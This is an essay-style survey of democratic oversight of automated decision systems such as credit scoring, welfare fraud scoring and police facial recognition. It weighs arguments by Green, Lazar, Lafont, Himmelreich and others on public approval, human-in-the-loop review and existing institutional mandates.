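# Democratic oversight of automated decisions when public deliberation is costly, politically unwanted or impossible

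## What democratic oversight of automated decisions means and what stands in its way

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about people, or to produce a score or recommendation that largely determines it. Lenders have long used credit scores this way. Public bodies now use software to screen reports of child maltreatment, check benefit claims, match faces against police photographs and select travellers for extra questioning at borders. Many writers hold that the people subject to these systems should have some control over them, which is usually called democratic oversight. This oversight takes time and money, officials often resist it, and for some decisions public discussion seems impossible.

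### What counts as an automated decision

The words "largely settles it" matter because organisations often keep a person somewhere in the process. In a German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, sent it negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Banks, however, refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the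 lender could not have given her one because it did not have the information.

Canada's test is much broader than the European one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes even a summary of a client's file on an officer's screen, but excludes a program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. The Canadian test is easier to apply, since nobody has to establish how heavily an officer relied on the score. But the European test suits the question of democratic control better because it picks out the cases in which power has moved from a person to a program.

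### The public and the official at the screen

Democratic oversight means that the people subject to a system control it, directly or through bodies that answer to them. It includes the power to change or stop the system. Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons among citizens, or a body standing in for them, before a collective choice, and it can take place without giving participants any power over that choice. In 2018 the RSA, a British charity, convened a citizens' jury of between 25 and 29 people for four days, with funding from the AI company DeepMind, and asked them under what conditions, if any, automated decisions were appropriate. A citizens' jury is related to the mini-public, in which citizens chosen by lottery study a question and make recommendations. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), the jurors wanted independent audits, a legal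 requirement for explanation and a right to appeal. They appear to have deliberated seriously, but they could not make any company or agency do what they recommended.

Lawmakers often use "human oversight" to mean something much narrower than democratic oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can monitor them, disregard their output or press a stop button. (These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, after a delay that the Future of Privacy Forum describes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.) The natural person, commonly called the human in the loop, is whoever has the job of watching the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes this from democratic ways of governing algorithms, such as people's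 councils and public task forces, and doubts that human checkers catch many errors. Even if a caseworker reviewing flagged benefit claims caught every error, she could clear the claimants whom the software had wrongly picked out but could not change how many people it picks out. She would also answer to her manager rather than to claimants.

The version of Canada's directive that set four levels of impact combined both kinds of control. At the two highest levels, a human had to make the final decision in each case, and the system also needed approval before it ran. At level three, the department's deputy head, who is a civil servant, gave this approval. Level four required approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers who answer to parliament, so only the approval at that level had a democratic element, though a rather distant one.

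### How a technical setting becomes a political choice

Some of a program's settings are a matter for engineers, but others are not. The following example and its numbers are invented to show why.

A welfare agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and overpays 2,000 of them. Its software gives every claimant a risk score, and the agency investigates everyone whose score is above a threshold. The agency can be strict and set a fairly low threshold, or be lenient and set a high one.

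| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Overpaid people caught | 700 | 1,200 |
| Overpaid people missed | 1,300 | 800 |
| Innocent people investigated | 800 | 3,800 |
| Claimants classified correctly | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The strict setting catches 500 more overpaid people than the lenient one, but it also investigates 3,000 more innocent people, or six for each extra catch. Whether that is worth it depends on how large the overpayments are and whether an investigation means a polite letter or two months without money. No measure of accuracy includes that information. The lenient setting classifies more people correctly than the strict one, but a program that flagged nobody would do better than either, at 98%. The strict setting does much better on the share of overpaid people found, at 60% compared with 35%. Choosing a measure therefore involves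 a view about which mistakes matter more.

The general form of the problem is quite simple. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, starts from the value that a decision-maker puts on each of four outcomes: catching an overpaid person (TP), investigating an innocent one (FP), leaving an innocent person alone (TN) and missing an overpaid one (FN). If the aim is to maximise expected value, the agency should flag a claimant when the probability *p* that it has overpaid her satisfies

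*p* > (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)]

Here TN − FP is the harm of investigating an innocent person, and TP − FN is the gain from catching an overpaid one. Suppose the gain is six times the harm. The formula then gives a threshold of one in seven, which is also the proportion of overpaid people among the 3,500 whom only the strict setting flags. So the agency should prefer the strict setting if a catch is worth more than six needless investigations, and the lenient one if it is worth less. Somebody has to make that value judgment before the formula can give a threshold. The formula also leaves out considerations many people would want to include, such as extra concern for the worst off.

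In practice, often no one makes this judgment. A common default is to act when the estimated probability exceeds one half, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats as a convention with no clear principle behind it. In the welfare example, this threshold would imply that a needless investigation is exactly as bad as a missed overpayment. It seems unlikely that anyone at the agency would have openly defended that view.

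Doctors have been more explicit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends basing thresholds on medical rather than statistical arguments. One of its examples is a 10% threshold for advanced surgery on a suspected malignant tumour, which accepts up to nine such operations on patients with benign tumours for every one on a patient with cancer. Before the operation, the same patient faces both the risk of needless surgery and the risk of a missed cancer, whereas with benefits the public purse gains when more cases are caught and innocent claimants bear the extra investigations. The welfare threshold is therefore a political choice as well as a difficult one, because it determines whose interests take priority.

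In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the confidence threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer "investigative leads", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), a joint investigation with the Guardian. DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That is a serious loss to a detective, even if some of the missing leads would have been wrong. Both sides had a real case, but police forces debated it among themselves, and the public learned of it from journalists more than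 a year later.

### What the public might decide, and when

Demands for democratic oversight mostly concern the rule that applies to all cases and the choice whether to automate at all. It would not be sensible to hold a public vote on whether to investigate a particular claimant, because there are too many claimants, their files are private, and majorities are poor judges of unpopular people. Criminal juries do decide individual cases, but they follow strict rules and hear only a few cases at a time.

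The rule includes the threshold, the data used to calculate the score and what happens to people above and below the threshold. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for instance, uses software to score reports of possible child maltreatment. According to a Boston Review (2024) essay on Josh Simons's book *Algorithms for the People*, reports that score above one threshold must be screened in for investigation, while low-scoring reports are screened out by default. Caseworkers can override these outcomes, but the county records and reviews their overrides. The choice of threshold therefore affects a great many families.

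When a US agency changes an ordinary regulation, it normally has to publish the proposal and take public comments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises work by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who point out that an agency can avoid this by updating a model, which changes the rule without any announcement. They see this as a threat to legitimacy, meaning an authority's right to make binding decisions, whether or not people believe it has that right. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that trade-offs between values need democratic backing, which no technical system can supply, however capable, although AI might help by laying out who would gain and who would lose.

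Adjusting the rule does not address an objection to the whole system. In their 2020 essay *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim ask, "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?" (Weak AI means software built for a narrow task.) Officials can consult at length without ever addressing that question. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents on three American systems, including Allegheny County's. The county reported six meetings on the project, but none of the documents show affected families as participants. The official documents also do not record, even to reject it, the complaint that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child.

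Still, rejecting the software also harms people. Boston Review makes this point against Simons, arguing that caseworkers have biases and bad days too, and that keeping the old system is as much a political choice as adopting a new one. A public debating whether to automate has to compare the program with how well the officials it would replace actually do their work.

The timing of oversight matters as well as its level. Prior authorisation is public approval that an agency must obtain before using a system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required this for surveillance technology since 2018. Departments publish a report, which the city council discusses at an open meeting before voting. Green wants something similar for government algorithms in high-stakes decisions. Contestation is a challenge to a system or a decision after it has taken effect, through appeals, courts, audits or complaints.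 EU data protection law gives people a right to contest many automated decisions about them. If nobody acts, a system that needs prior authorisation stays off, while one subject only to contestation keeps running.

Unlike an appeal, which usually concerns one case, a legal challenge can bring down a whole scheme, but this may take a long time. Australia's Robodebt program sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay welfare money and ran for years before legal challenges exposed its flaws, as Eduardo Albrecht recounts in the Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025).

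### Cost, political will and impossibility

Oakland, California, has one of the stronger American laws on prior authorisation. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The commission has nine volunteer members, and Pandey and Saxena report that it had no full-time staff to gather information from city departments. It therefore lacks the resources to perform the role the law gives it. This is the obstacle of cost, which includes time and expertise as well as money.

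Detroit illustrates a lack of political will, where those in power could allow oversight but do not. Its police department began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that had received no public input or council approval. The city council was able to consider such a contract, as it showed by voting on one in 2020.

The remaining obstacle is that public deliberation may be impossible. A decision may come too fast for discussion, depend on secrets, be one of millions like it, or rest on a model that nobody can explain. Albrecht thinks government systems in general are already "too fast and too ubiquitous for any human to keep up with". This is hard to dispute for single decisions, but much less convincing for thresholds, which an agency may leave unchanged for months, or for the decision to buy the software.

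People who run automated decision systems can excuse a lack of democratic oversight by saying that it costs too much, that they do not want it, or that it cannot be done. These excuses are different but easy to confuse. If the problem is cost, one can ask how much oversight would cost, what that is being compared with, and whether a cheaper method would do. An official who simply does not want oversight has given no reason why the public should go without it. Real impossibility is the most serious of the three, since it makes little sense to demand what nobody can do, but it leaves open whether a government should use a system that nobody can oversee.

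These excuses also get confused in practice, sometimes to the benefit of those who make them. SCHUFA's scoring was opaque to the woman who asked about it, but the company had the weights and declined to disclose them. National security secrecy comes closer to making public deliberation impossible, and Canada exempts national security systems from its directive. Yet the Government of Canada still advises departments to follow every requirement that would not harm security, so secrecy excuses only particular omissions. Oakland's commission faced two obstacles at once. It was short of staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to hand over documents it had requested. A larger budget would have helped with the staff shortage but not with any refusal to hand over documents.

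## The case for public approval before a system is used

An official needs an excuse for leaving the public out only if the public had a claim to be asked. The most demanding view of democratic oversight holds that the public has this claim whenever the stakes are high, so no agency or company should use software to make serious decisions about people until the public, or a body that answers to it, has agreed. Scholars have defended this view on several grounds, some of which support less than approval in advance.

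### Whether to use a system at all

Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim object to treating an unfair algorithm as a faulty product that its makers need only repair. One of their examples, quoted in The Hastings Center's prize announcement, *Award-Winning Essay* (2020), is predictive policing, the use of past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. American police have patrolled Black, Indigenous and Latino communities too heavily and so have recorded more of the crime there. Software that learns from those records will tend to send police back to the same communities. Engineers can try to correct for this, but even with better forecasts, a city would still have to decide whether to use them to direct its police, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

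The question of public approval comes first because asking how to make a system fairer assumes that somebody will run it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that much research on fair algorithms makes this assumption and so supports whoever holds power. They compare running a system to managing a friend's money. Someone may be a far better investor than her friend and care about him a great deal, but this does not entitle her to run his accounts.

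Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim want the public to help decide "whether and how AI will be deployed and to what ends". They also want accountability after deployment, but think it means little if society never had the chance to ask that question first. So far, though, they have shown only that the question is not technical. A minister or a judge could answer it without consulting anyone, so the view needs a further argument for why the public should have a say.

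### Political equality

Stone and Mittelstadt offer one, which runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: People who design or run an automated decision system can make decisions that affect others without needing their agreement.

Premise 2: Among equals, using such power well does not by itself give anyone a right to it.

Premise 3: In high-stakes cases, neither individual consent nor principles that every reasonable person accepts can supply that right.

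Premise 4: What remains is a process that gives everyone equal influence, so that nobody rules over anybody else.

Conclusion: High-stakes systems need democratic authorisation.

The premise about consent is fairly secure, because a defendant cannot take his case to a court that does not use risk scores, and outside the courts, people with little money have the fewest alternatives. Shared principles are not specific enough. Nearly everyone accepts that courts should respect basic rights, but that does not determine how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime.

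The general case for public approval comes from work on the state. Niko Kolodny argues that democracy lets people live under common rules without any of them being inferior to the others. Thomas Christiano argues that giving people an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise, even when they disagree about justice.

In *Algorithms for the People*, Josh Simons, a political theorist who later became a Labour MP, applies political equality to software. Beyond an equal vote, he takes political equality to mean that citizens create a common life together and that every institution in a democracy has some responsibility to prevent domination. His proposed AI Equality Act would require institutions that use predictive tools to show that they have made reasonable efforts to avoid worsening social inequalities and, in some contexts, to reduce them. He also wants participation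 "every step of the way", so a single vote before launch would not satisfy him.

Boston Review praises the book but doubts that software raises the stakes, because decisions about vulnerable children were just as serious when caseworkers made them alone. If that is right, and equality requires public approval of the software, it seems to require public approval of the caseworkers' manual too.

Part of the answer is that software concentrates power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and that some American judges consult on bail and sentencing. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition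 of fairness to another. A defender of the equality argument could also accept that the manual needs approval, which would make the view more consistent but require much more public deliberation.

Some evidence suggests that people value having a say apart from what it gets them. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think it fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may just have discovered that the division was already good. People can also think a system legitimate when it is not, as Stone and Mittelstadt stress, so an experiment on perceptions can give the equality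 argument only modest support.

### The duty to explain

Lazar's own argument concerns explanation rather than influence:

1. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Agencies and companies now use software to do this.
2. Governing power is permissible only if the right people hold it and exercise it through proper procedures.
3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that these conditions hold.
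4. They cannot determine this unless those in power explain their decisions.

Those who govern by software therefore owe the whole community an explanation. The woman who asked SCHUFA about her credit score wanted an explanation of her own case. Even an answer that satisfied her would have left everyone else unable to judge whether a private company should have so much influence over who gets a loan. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that the public explanation must cover the decision rules, whether the training data are suitable as evidence, how robust the process is, and whether the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

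Public approval before use is a demanding requirement because these systems are opaque. Lazar traces their opacity to secrecy, to the complexity of many-layered products, and to models that learn patterns too intricate for people to follow. A company can end the secrecy by publishing what it knows, but it cannot explain a model that it does not understand itself. That raises the question of whether anyone should govern with such a model at all.

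An agency could publish a full explanation of a system the day after launching it without public approval, and people could still determine whether the agency was governing them properly. Lazar's argument therefore supports approval in advance only if we add the premise that people must receive the explanation while they can still refuse the system.

### Shortcuts and blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont comes closer to supplying that premise in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019). For her, self-government means that nobody forces people to obey laws they cannot, on reflection, endorse as at least reasonable. They can still defer to others, as they do whenever they elect a representative, provided they can examine the reasons for a decision and contest it. Deference becomes blind when they have to accept a decision whatever the reasons for it. Lafont finds blind deference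 in three popular shortcuts: settling a matter by majority vote, leaving it to experts, and leaving it to a randomly chosen group of citizens.

Later writers argue that software carries the authority of experts and also has a reputation for neutrality, so officials who use it feel even less need to give reasons. *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) similarly criticises a "technocratic shortcut" that denies the political character of AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme fits this pattern. An ombudsman found that it fell short on transparency and fair procedure, and a parliamentary inquiry linked its severe consequences to the exclusion of affected citizens from its design.

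Lafont's argument would go too far if it ruled out all blind deference. Most people cross bridges without examining the engineering, and few would want a public hearing on software that sorts pothole reports. Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that one should ask how much blind deference a practice involves rather than reject all such deference. That seems right, and it means the argument is strongest for rules that have serious effects and rest on contestable reasons, such as a welfare agency's threshold for investigating people.

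Lafont's account also raises a problem for some supporters of democratic oversight. If a citizens' jury could give a system binding approval, everyone outside the jury would have to defer to about two dozen strangers. The RSA's jury had no such power, which is partly a strength on Lafont's account.

### Why approval should come first

The reasons for requiring approval in advance are largely practical, since Lafont's citizens could also reflect on a system that was already running, and a council that could switch off any system at any time would have plenty of influence over it. Zimmermann (2024) argues in *Democratizing AI* that when companies deploy first, they dictate the nature and scope of the technology, and citizens and governments can only react. By then an agency may well have signed a contract and reorganised its staff, which makes withdrawal costly. Green adds that a right to human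 review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

Approval in advance is not enough. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy also depends on citizens' ability to revoke consent, and that operators cannot fully understand a system without hearing from people who have dealt with it. A council that votes before launch can rely only on forecasts and trials, so it would be wise to set a date for a second vote.

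### Human checking as a substitute

Governments commonly settle for a human in the loop instead of public approval, and Green devotes much of his case for public approval to showing that this does not work. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk tools.

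| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can add a token human |
| Emphasises that staff may use their discretion | 14 | People tend to override the software at the wrong times |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

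Green found these documents by searching, and a quarter of them concern American risk tools, so the proportions are weak evidence. His main claim does not depend on them. He argues that people cannot reliably do the checking, however a policy is worded.

Some checkers trust software too much. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other checkers trust software too little, or in the wrong cases. American judges frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. In several experiments, adding explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Some checkers do better, such as staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

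Green thinks the difficulty lies in the task itself. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a related problem in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. But if scores may never change a sentence, they cannot improve sentencing, and there is no reason to use them.

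Human checking also gives the people in charge someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although they had not chosen to buy the system and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

More recent research mostly supports Green. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a model was right 90% of the time on its own, but participants who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. With a weak model, participants reached 57%, which was not significantly better than the model alone. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI tend to do well together where people were already better than the AI, and badly where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human checking will become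 less useful as software improves. However, detecting lies in an experiment is quite different from reviewing benefit claims.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives a more mixed picture. One study it covers found that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, though worse than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk tools reported small reductions in incarceration and reoffending.

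These findings are compatible with Green's, because staff with a tool can do better than staff without it and still be poor at catching its mistakes. An agency deciding whether to buy a decent tool should mainly consider whether it improves on what staff do now. But a policy that permits a faulty tool on the assumption that staff will correct it needs evidence that they do, and there is little such evidence.

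Better working conditions might help overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that they know they may override the software, practise on cases where it was wrong, suffer no career penalty for disagreeing with it, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Few people could check a system properly without these measures, but Green doubts that they would be enough, since training reduces excessive deference to machines without eliminating it. Behaviour can also change after the training ends. Judges in Kentucky, for example, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

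### Green's two stages

Green would instead make agencies justify a high-stakes algorithm before they use it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report showing that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that any planned human oversight works.

Some uses would fail at once because they cross a "red line", such as those critics have proposed for facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trust requires tests on the specific task and openness about the code and training data, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the software, and he thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion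 and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may involve the algorithm only if research shows that it helps.

At the invented welfare agency, estimating who has been overpaid is largely a matter of prediction, so a well-tested score might qualify. But an official should decide whether to stop someone's payments during an investigation, because that depends on hardship, honest mistakes and much else that the score leaves out.

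The report also needs experimental evidence about the people who will use the tool. Green suggests testing the tool first with members of the public, which is quick, and then with practitioners. The agency should go ahead only if the results suggest that people make better decisions with the tool and can perform the checks expected of them. It must also plan to monitor users afterwards, for instance by recording overrides and looking for racial disparities. None of the policies Green surveyed required experiments of this kind before adoption.

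In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. For cities, Green's model is the council vote that Cambridge requires for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the notice-and-comment procedure that already applies to regulations. This is weaker than it sounds, because the agency still makes the rule and commenters cannot reject it, though courts often review whether the agency responded to the comments. If approval means that someone outside the agency can reject the algorithm, Green needs a legislative vote or something similar.

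Green's evidence that individual checkers fail does not show that a council would do better. Councillors would also have to judge software that many of them barely understand, and Green calls robust public participation in these decisions an open challenge. His better argument is that even perfect checking does not settle whether a system should be used at all. People who object to facial recognition surveillance have no reason to welcome a version that never makes a mistake, so they need a say in whether it is used.

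### Which systems, and whose approval

Green's process applies above "a certain threshold of high-stakes applications", but he does not specify the threshold. One could set it by the harm to each person, which would cover bail, child protection and benefits. Lazar points out that small effects also add up. Whether a platform promotes one person's post hardly matters, but its general rule for promoting posts can affect public debate across a whole country. Stone and Mittelstadt instead ask whether software creates a new power relation, either by bringing in a new decision-maker or by changing what an existing one can do. An employer who already has the legal power to hire and fire may need no new authorisation to screen applicants with software, but a company whose product influences bail decisions does need it.

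It seems best to combine these tests and require approval where a system can do serious harm, singly or in aggregate, and no elected body has already authorised the power involved. Even this could produce a long list. The 2020 report on federal AI summarised in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* covered 142 departments, agencies and subagencies. Legislators with too many systems to approve would soon stop reading about them. They would also have to decide which later updates to a model need another vote.

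Who counts as the public is a harder question. Wielinga and Buijsman, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, hold that a group should govern a system to the extent that the system shapes the group's actions. The electorate is often a different group. Voters who never claim benefits could choose the welfare agency's strict setting knowing they would never be investigated. Visa applicants and many travellers at a border have no vote, and Lazar's duty of explanation does not clearly cover them because it is owed to members of the political community.

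*To Democratize Algorithms* therefore calls for processes that give oppressed groups the power to resist technologies that reinforce their subordination. This power looks more like a veto than an equal vote, so it is hard to reconcile with equal influence. A veto may still be defensible, because equal votes plausibly do not give people equal influence when their circumstances are very unequal, but this argument does not settle which groups should have a veto or over what. A more modest rule would leave the vote with an elected body and require the agency to consult the people most affected and publish what they said. This rule would not protect a minority from a determined majority, so courts and basic rights would still be necessary.

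Approval by an elected council is enough for most of these arguments. Stone and Mittelstadt deny that equal influence requires direct democracy, and Lafont accepts deference to representatives if citizens can examine and contest their reasons. A council that publishes the agency's report, debates it openly and can refuse approval would largely meet both demands. It would also avoid part of the objection in Himmelreich (2022), *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which targets direct and broad participation. Simons would want more, as would Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim, who call for oversight by "all members of society".

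A vote means less if hardly anyone knows what it is about. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under names that don't identify the maker, such as HessenData and VeRA. A state parliament could approve such a system by a large majority while most of its voters had never heard of the supplier. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, complains that there has been too little informed debate about whether citizens want a foreign company in their security infrastructure. She looks to journalists and activists to expose such deals before governments complete them.

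## The case that existing institutions or good results are enough

When a German state parliament votes on police software, the public is already involved in one sense, because voters elected the parliament. Some critics of public approval think this is generally enough and that asking citizens directly adds little. Others care more about how well decisions turn out than about who makes them. They think a program's results may justify using it if it finds overpayments more accurately than officials do, or awards contracts more honestly. Both groups would reject a general duty to consult the public about software, but a good reply to one group often fails to address the other's argument.

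### What Himmelreich opposes

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, is the best-known critic of wider participation. The demand he opposes is that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich makes five objections to it:

1. It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not by itself need the kind of legitimation that democracy provides.
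2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with institutions that already exist.
3. Participation takes a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks things that matter and new moral problems arise.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompted the demand.

Himmelreich still wants democratic institutions to control coarse-grained decisions, such as the standards a system must meet. He would leave fine-grained ones, such as which data to train a model on, to experts, developers and entrepreneurs, because democratic decision-making takes more resources than small technical choices justify. A parliament might, for instance, limit how many innocent claimants a welfare agency may investigate, and engineers would work out how to stay within the limit. Representative governments regulate bridges and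 medicines in much the same way.

He does not think present arrangements are good enough either. His paper ends by recommending more democratic quality in "the administrative and executive elements of collective decision making", so an agency that bought a system without telling anyone could not cite him in its defence. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, disagree with him on much, but they point out that he favours a deliberative approach to governing AI, despite his paper's title.

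*Power to the People?* (2022) defends participation in AI but concedes part of his case. It accepts that participation is not the best way to settle norms that belong with democratic institutions and laws. It also admits that the benefits of participation are hard to measure.

### Whether software needs its own mandate

Himmelreich thinks three things create a demand for democratic legitimation: coercion, a pervasive impact on people's lives, and schemes of social cooperation, such as taxation. States involve all three, so citizens can reasonably ask why they should accept a state's authority. He argues that AI on its own involves none of them. When a court uses a risk score in deciding to jail someone, for example, the coercion comes from the court, which already has legal authority.

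Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense. Medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it, so nobody can live an ordinary modern life without being subject to it. They also deny that one can separate a program's impact from that of the surrounding society, because developers build values into the program, for instance when they choose a definition of fairness.

The reply about coercion defines the word too broadly. By that standard electricity also coerces people, yet few would conclude that citizens should help design the grid's transformers. The point about values is stronger, but Himmelreich could accept it and draw the opposite conclusion. If a program and the institution that runs it are inseparable, perhaps the institution's mandate covers both.

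Wielinga and Buijsman make a stronger case by using Himmelreich's own criteria. Social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so their impact cannot be attributed to an older institution. Government systems that check benefit claims are plainly part of a coercive scheme. Yet civil servants often develop them without any policy choice by elected politicians, as a study of Dutch municipalities by Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn illustrates. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that a system would not dominate people if an elected government had ordered it, although it could still oppress a minority. This concession brings them fairly close to Himmelreich's position.

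The remaining disagreement is about what an old mandate covers. A law that requires an agency to recover overpayments clearly covers a clerk who reads files, but it is much less clear that it covers a model that ranks every claimant in the country by suspicion, which legislators may not have had in mind. Himmelreich gives a good reason to start from the existing mandate, but an official who relies on it still has to show that it covers the new system.

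The objection that existing institutions make further democratic oversight redundant has the same problem. Wielinga and Buijsman note that EU citizens elect the governments that made the AI Act, but that such a law leaves open many choices that shape people's lives. If a law required all generative AI to watermark its output, they say, nobody could infer that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with generative AI. This example is weaker than it looks, because legislatures deliberately leave most things to individuals and firms, and if a law doesn't mention translators, ordinary employment law may simply apply.

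The reply works better for public bodies. Detroit had a city council that could vote on facial recognition, but the police signed their first contract without a council vote. A rule requiring the police to go to the council would have been useful there, even though a new citizens' assembly might well have been redundant. Himmelreich's argument doesn't count against such a rule.

Himmelreich's division between coarse and fine decisions is also harder to apply than it sounds. The invented welfare agency's threshold determines whether the agency investigates 3,000 more innocent people, yet it looks like a very fine decision because it is one number in a settings file. Himmelreich could reply that the threshold is a coarse decision and belongs with the legislature. But then somebody has to find the political choices among the technical ones, and legislators cannot do that unless the agency discloses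 its choices.

### Who has time to take part

Himmelreich objects to participation as wasteful and unfair. It takes money and time, and it may also produce worse decisions. Marginalised people, he writes, lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" or the freedom to organise, and this taints the process. If a welfare agency held evening hearings about its software, retired taxpayers could attend more easily than single parents on benefits. *Power to the People?* likewise observes that participation typically leaves out the very worst-off, including people who have low literacy or are outside the right networks.

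Wielinga and Buijsman, drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, add that people who do take part may end up working for the organisation they are supposed to check. For example, a panel of claimants could spot flaws that the agency's staff had missed, and the main effect might be a smoother launch. Pohlhaus compares this with expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible.

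They propose that organisers pay participants and record what participants say, so that anyone can check whether it had an effect. Organisers should also concentrate on whether and how to use a system, because helping to design one takes more work and gives less control. The agency would have to find another way to represent claimants who are too ill to take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everyone. They accept that the costs are high but think they are justified.

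Paying participants makes participation fairer but more expensive, and how much to spend on it is a budget question. The fairness objection also applies to ordinary politics, which favours people with time and money because lobbying a minister, hiring a lawyer and writing a persuasive letter to a representative take both. Himmelreich would need to show that public participation is more skewed than ordinary politics. That may well be true of open hearings, but it seems less likely for a paid panel chosen by lottery.

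Officials may also accept the objection too readily because it is convenient. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* criticizes institutions for often sidelining participation as too slow, complex or costly.

Maas and Moreno Inglés worry more about power than about cost. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation". On its lowest rungs, officials merely educate or manipulate citizens. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein calls tokenism, officials consult people but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share or control the decision. The RSA's citizens' jury would sit somewhere in the middle because it could only make recommendations. Maas and Moreno Inglés think much participation in AI is there too, because participants usually cannot refuse the system, and companies can use their presence to make a product look legitimate.

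They therefore agree with Himmelreich that participatory AI is flawed as it stands, but reject the conclusion that one should oppose it. They want to give it "teeth" through regulation and outside audits, and to explore other forms of ownership for the companies that build AI. Because these are institutional reforms, the practical gap between them and Himmelreich is smaller than the two papers' titles suggest. They and Himmelreich still disagree about whether affected groups should hold some decision-making power themselves or rely on better representatives.

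### Blind spots and injustice

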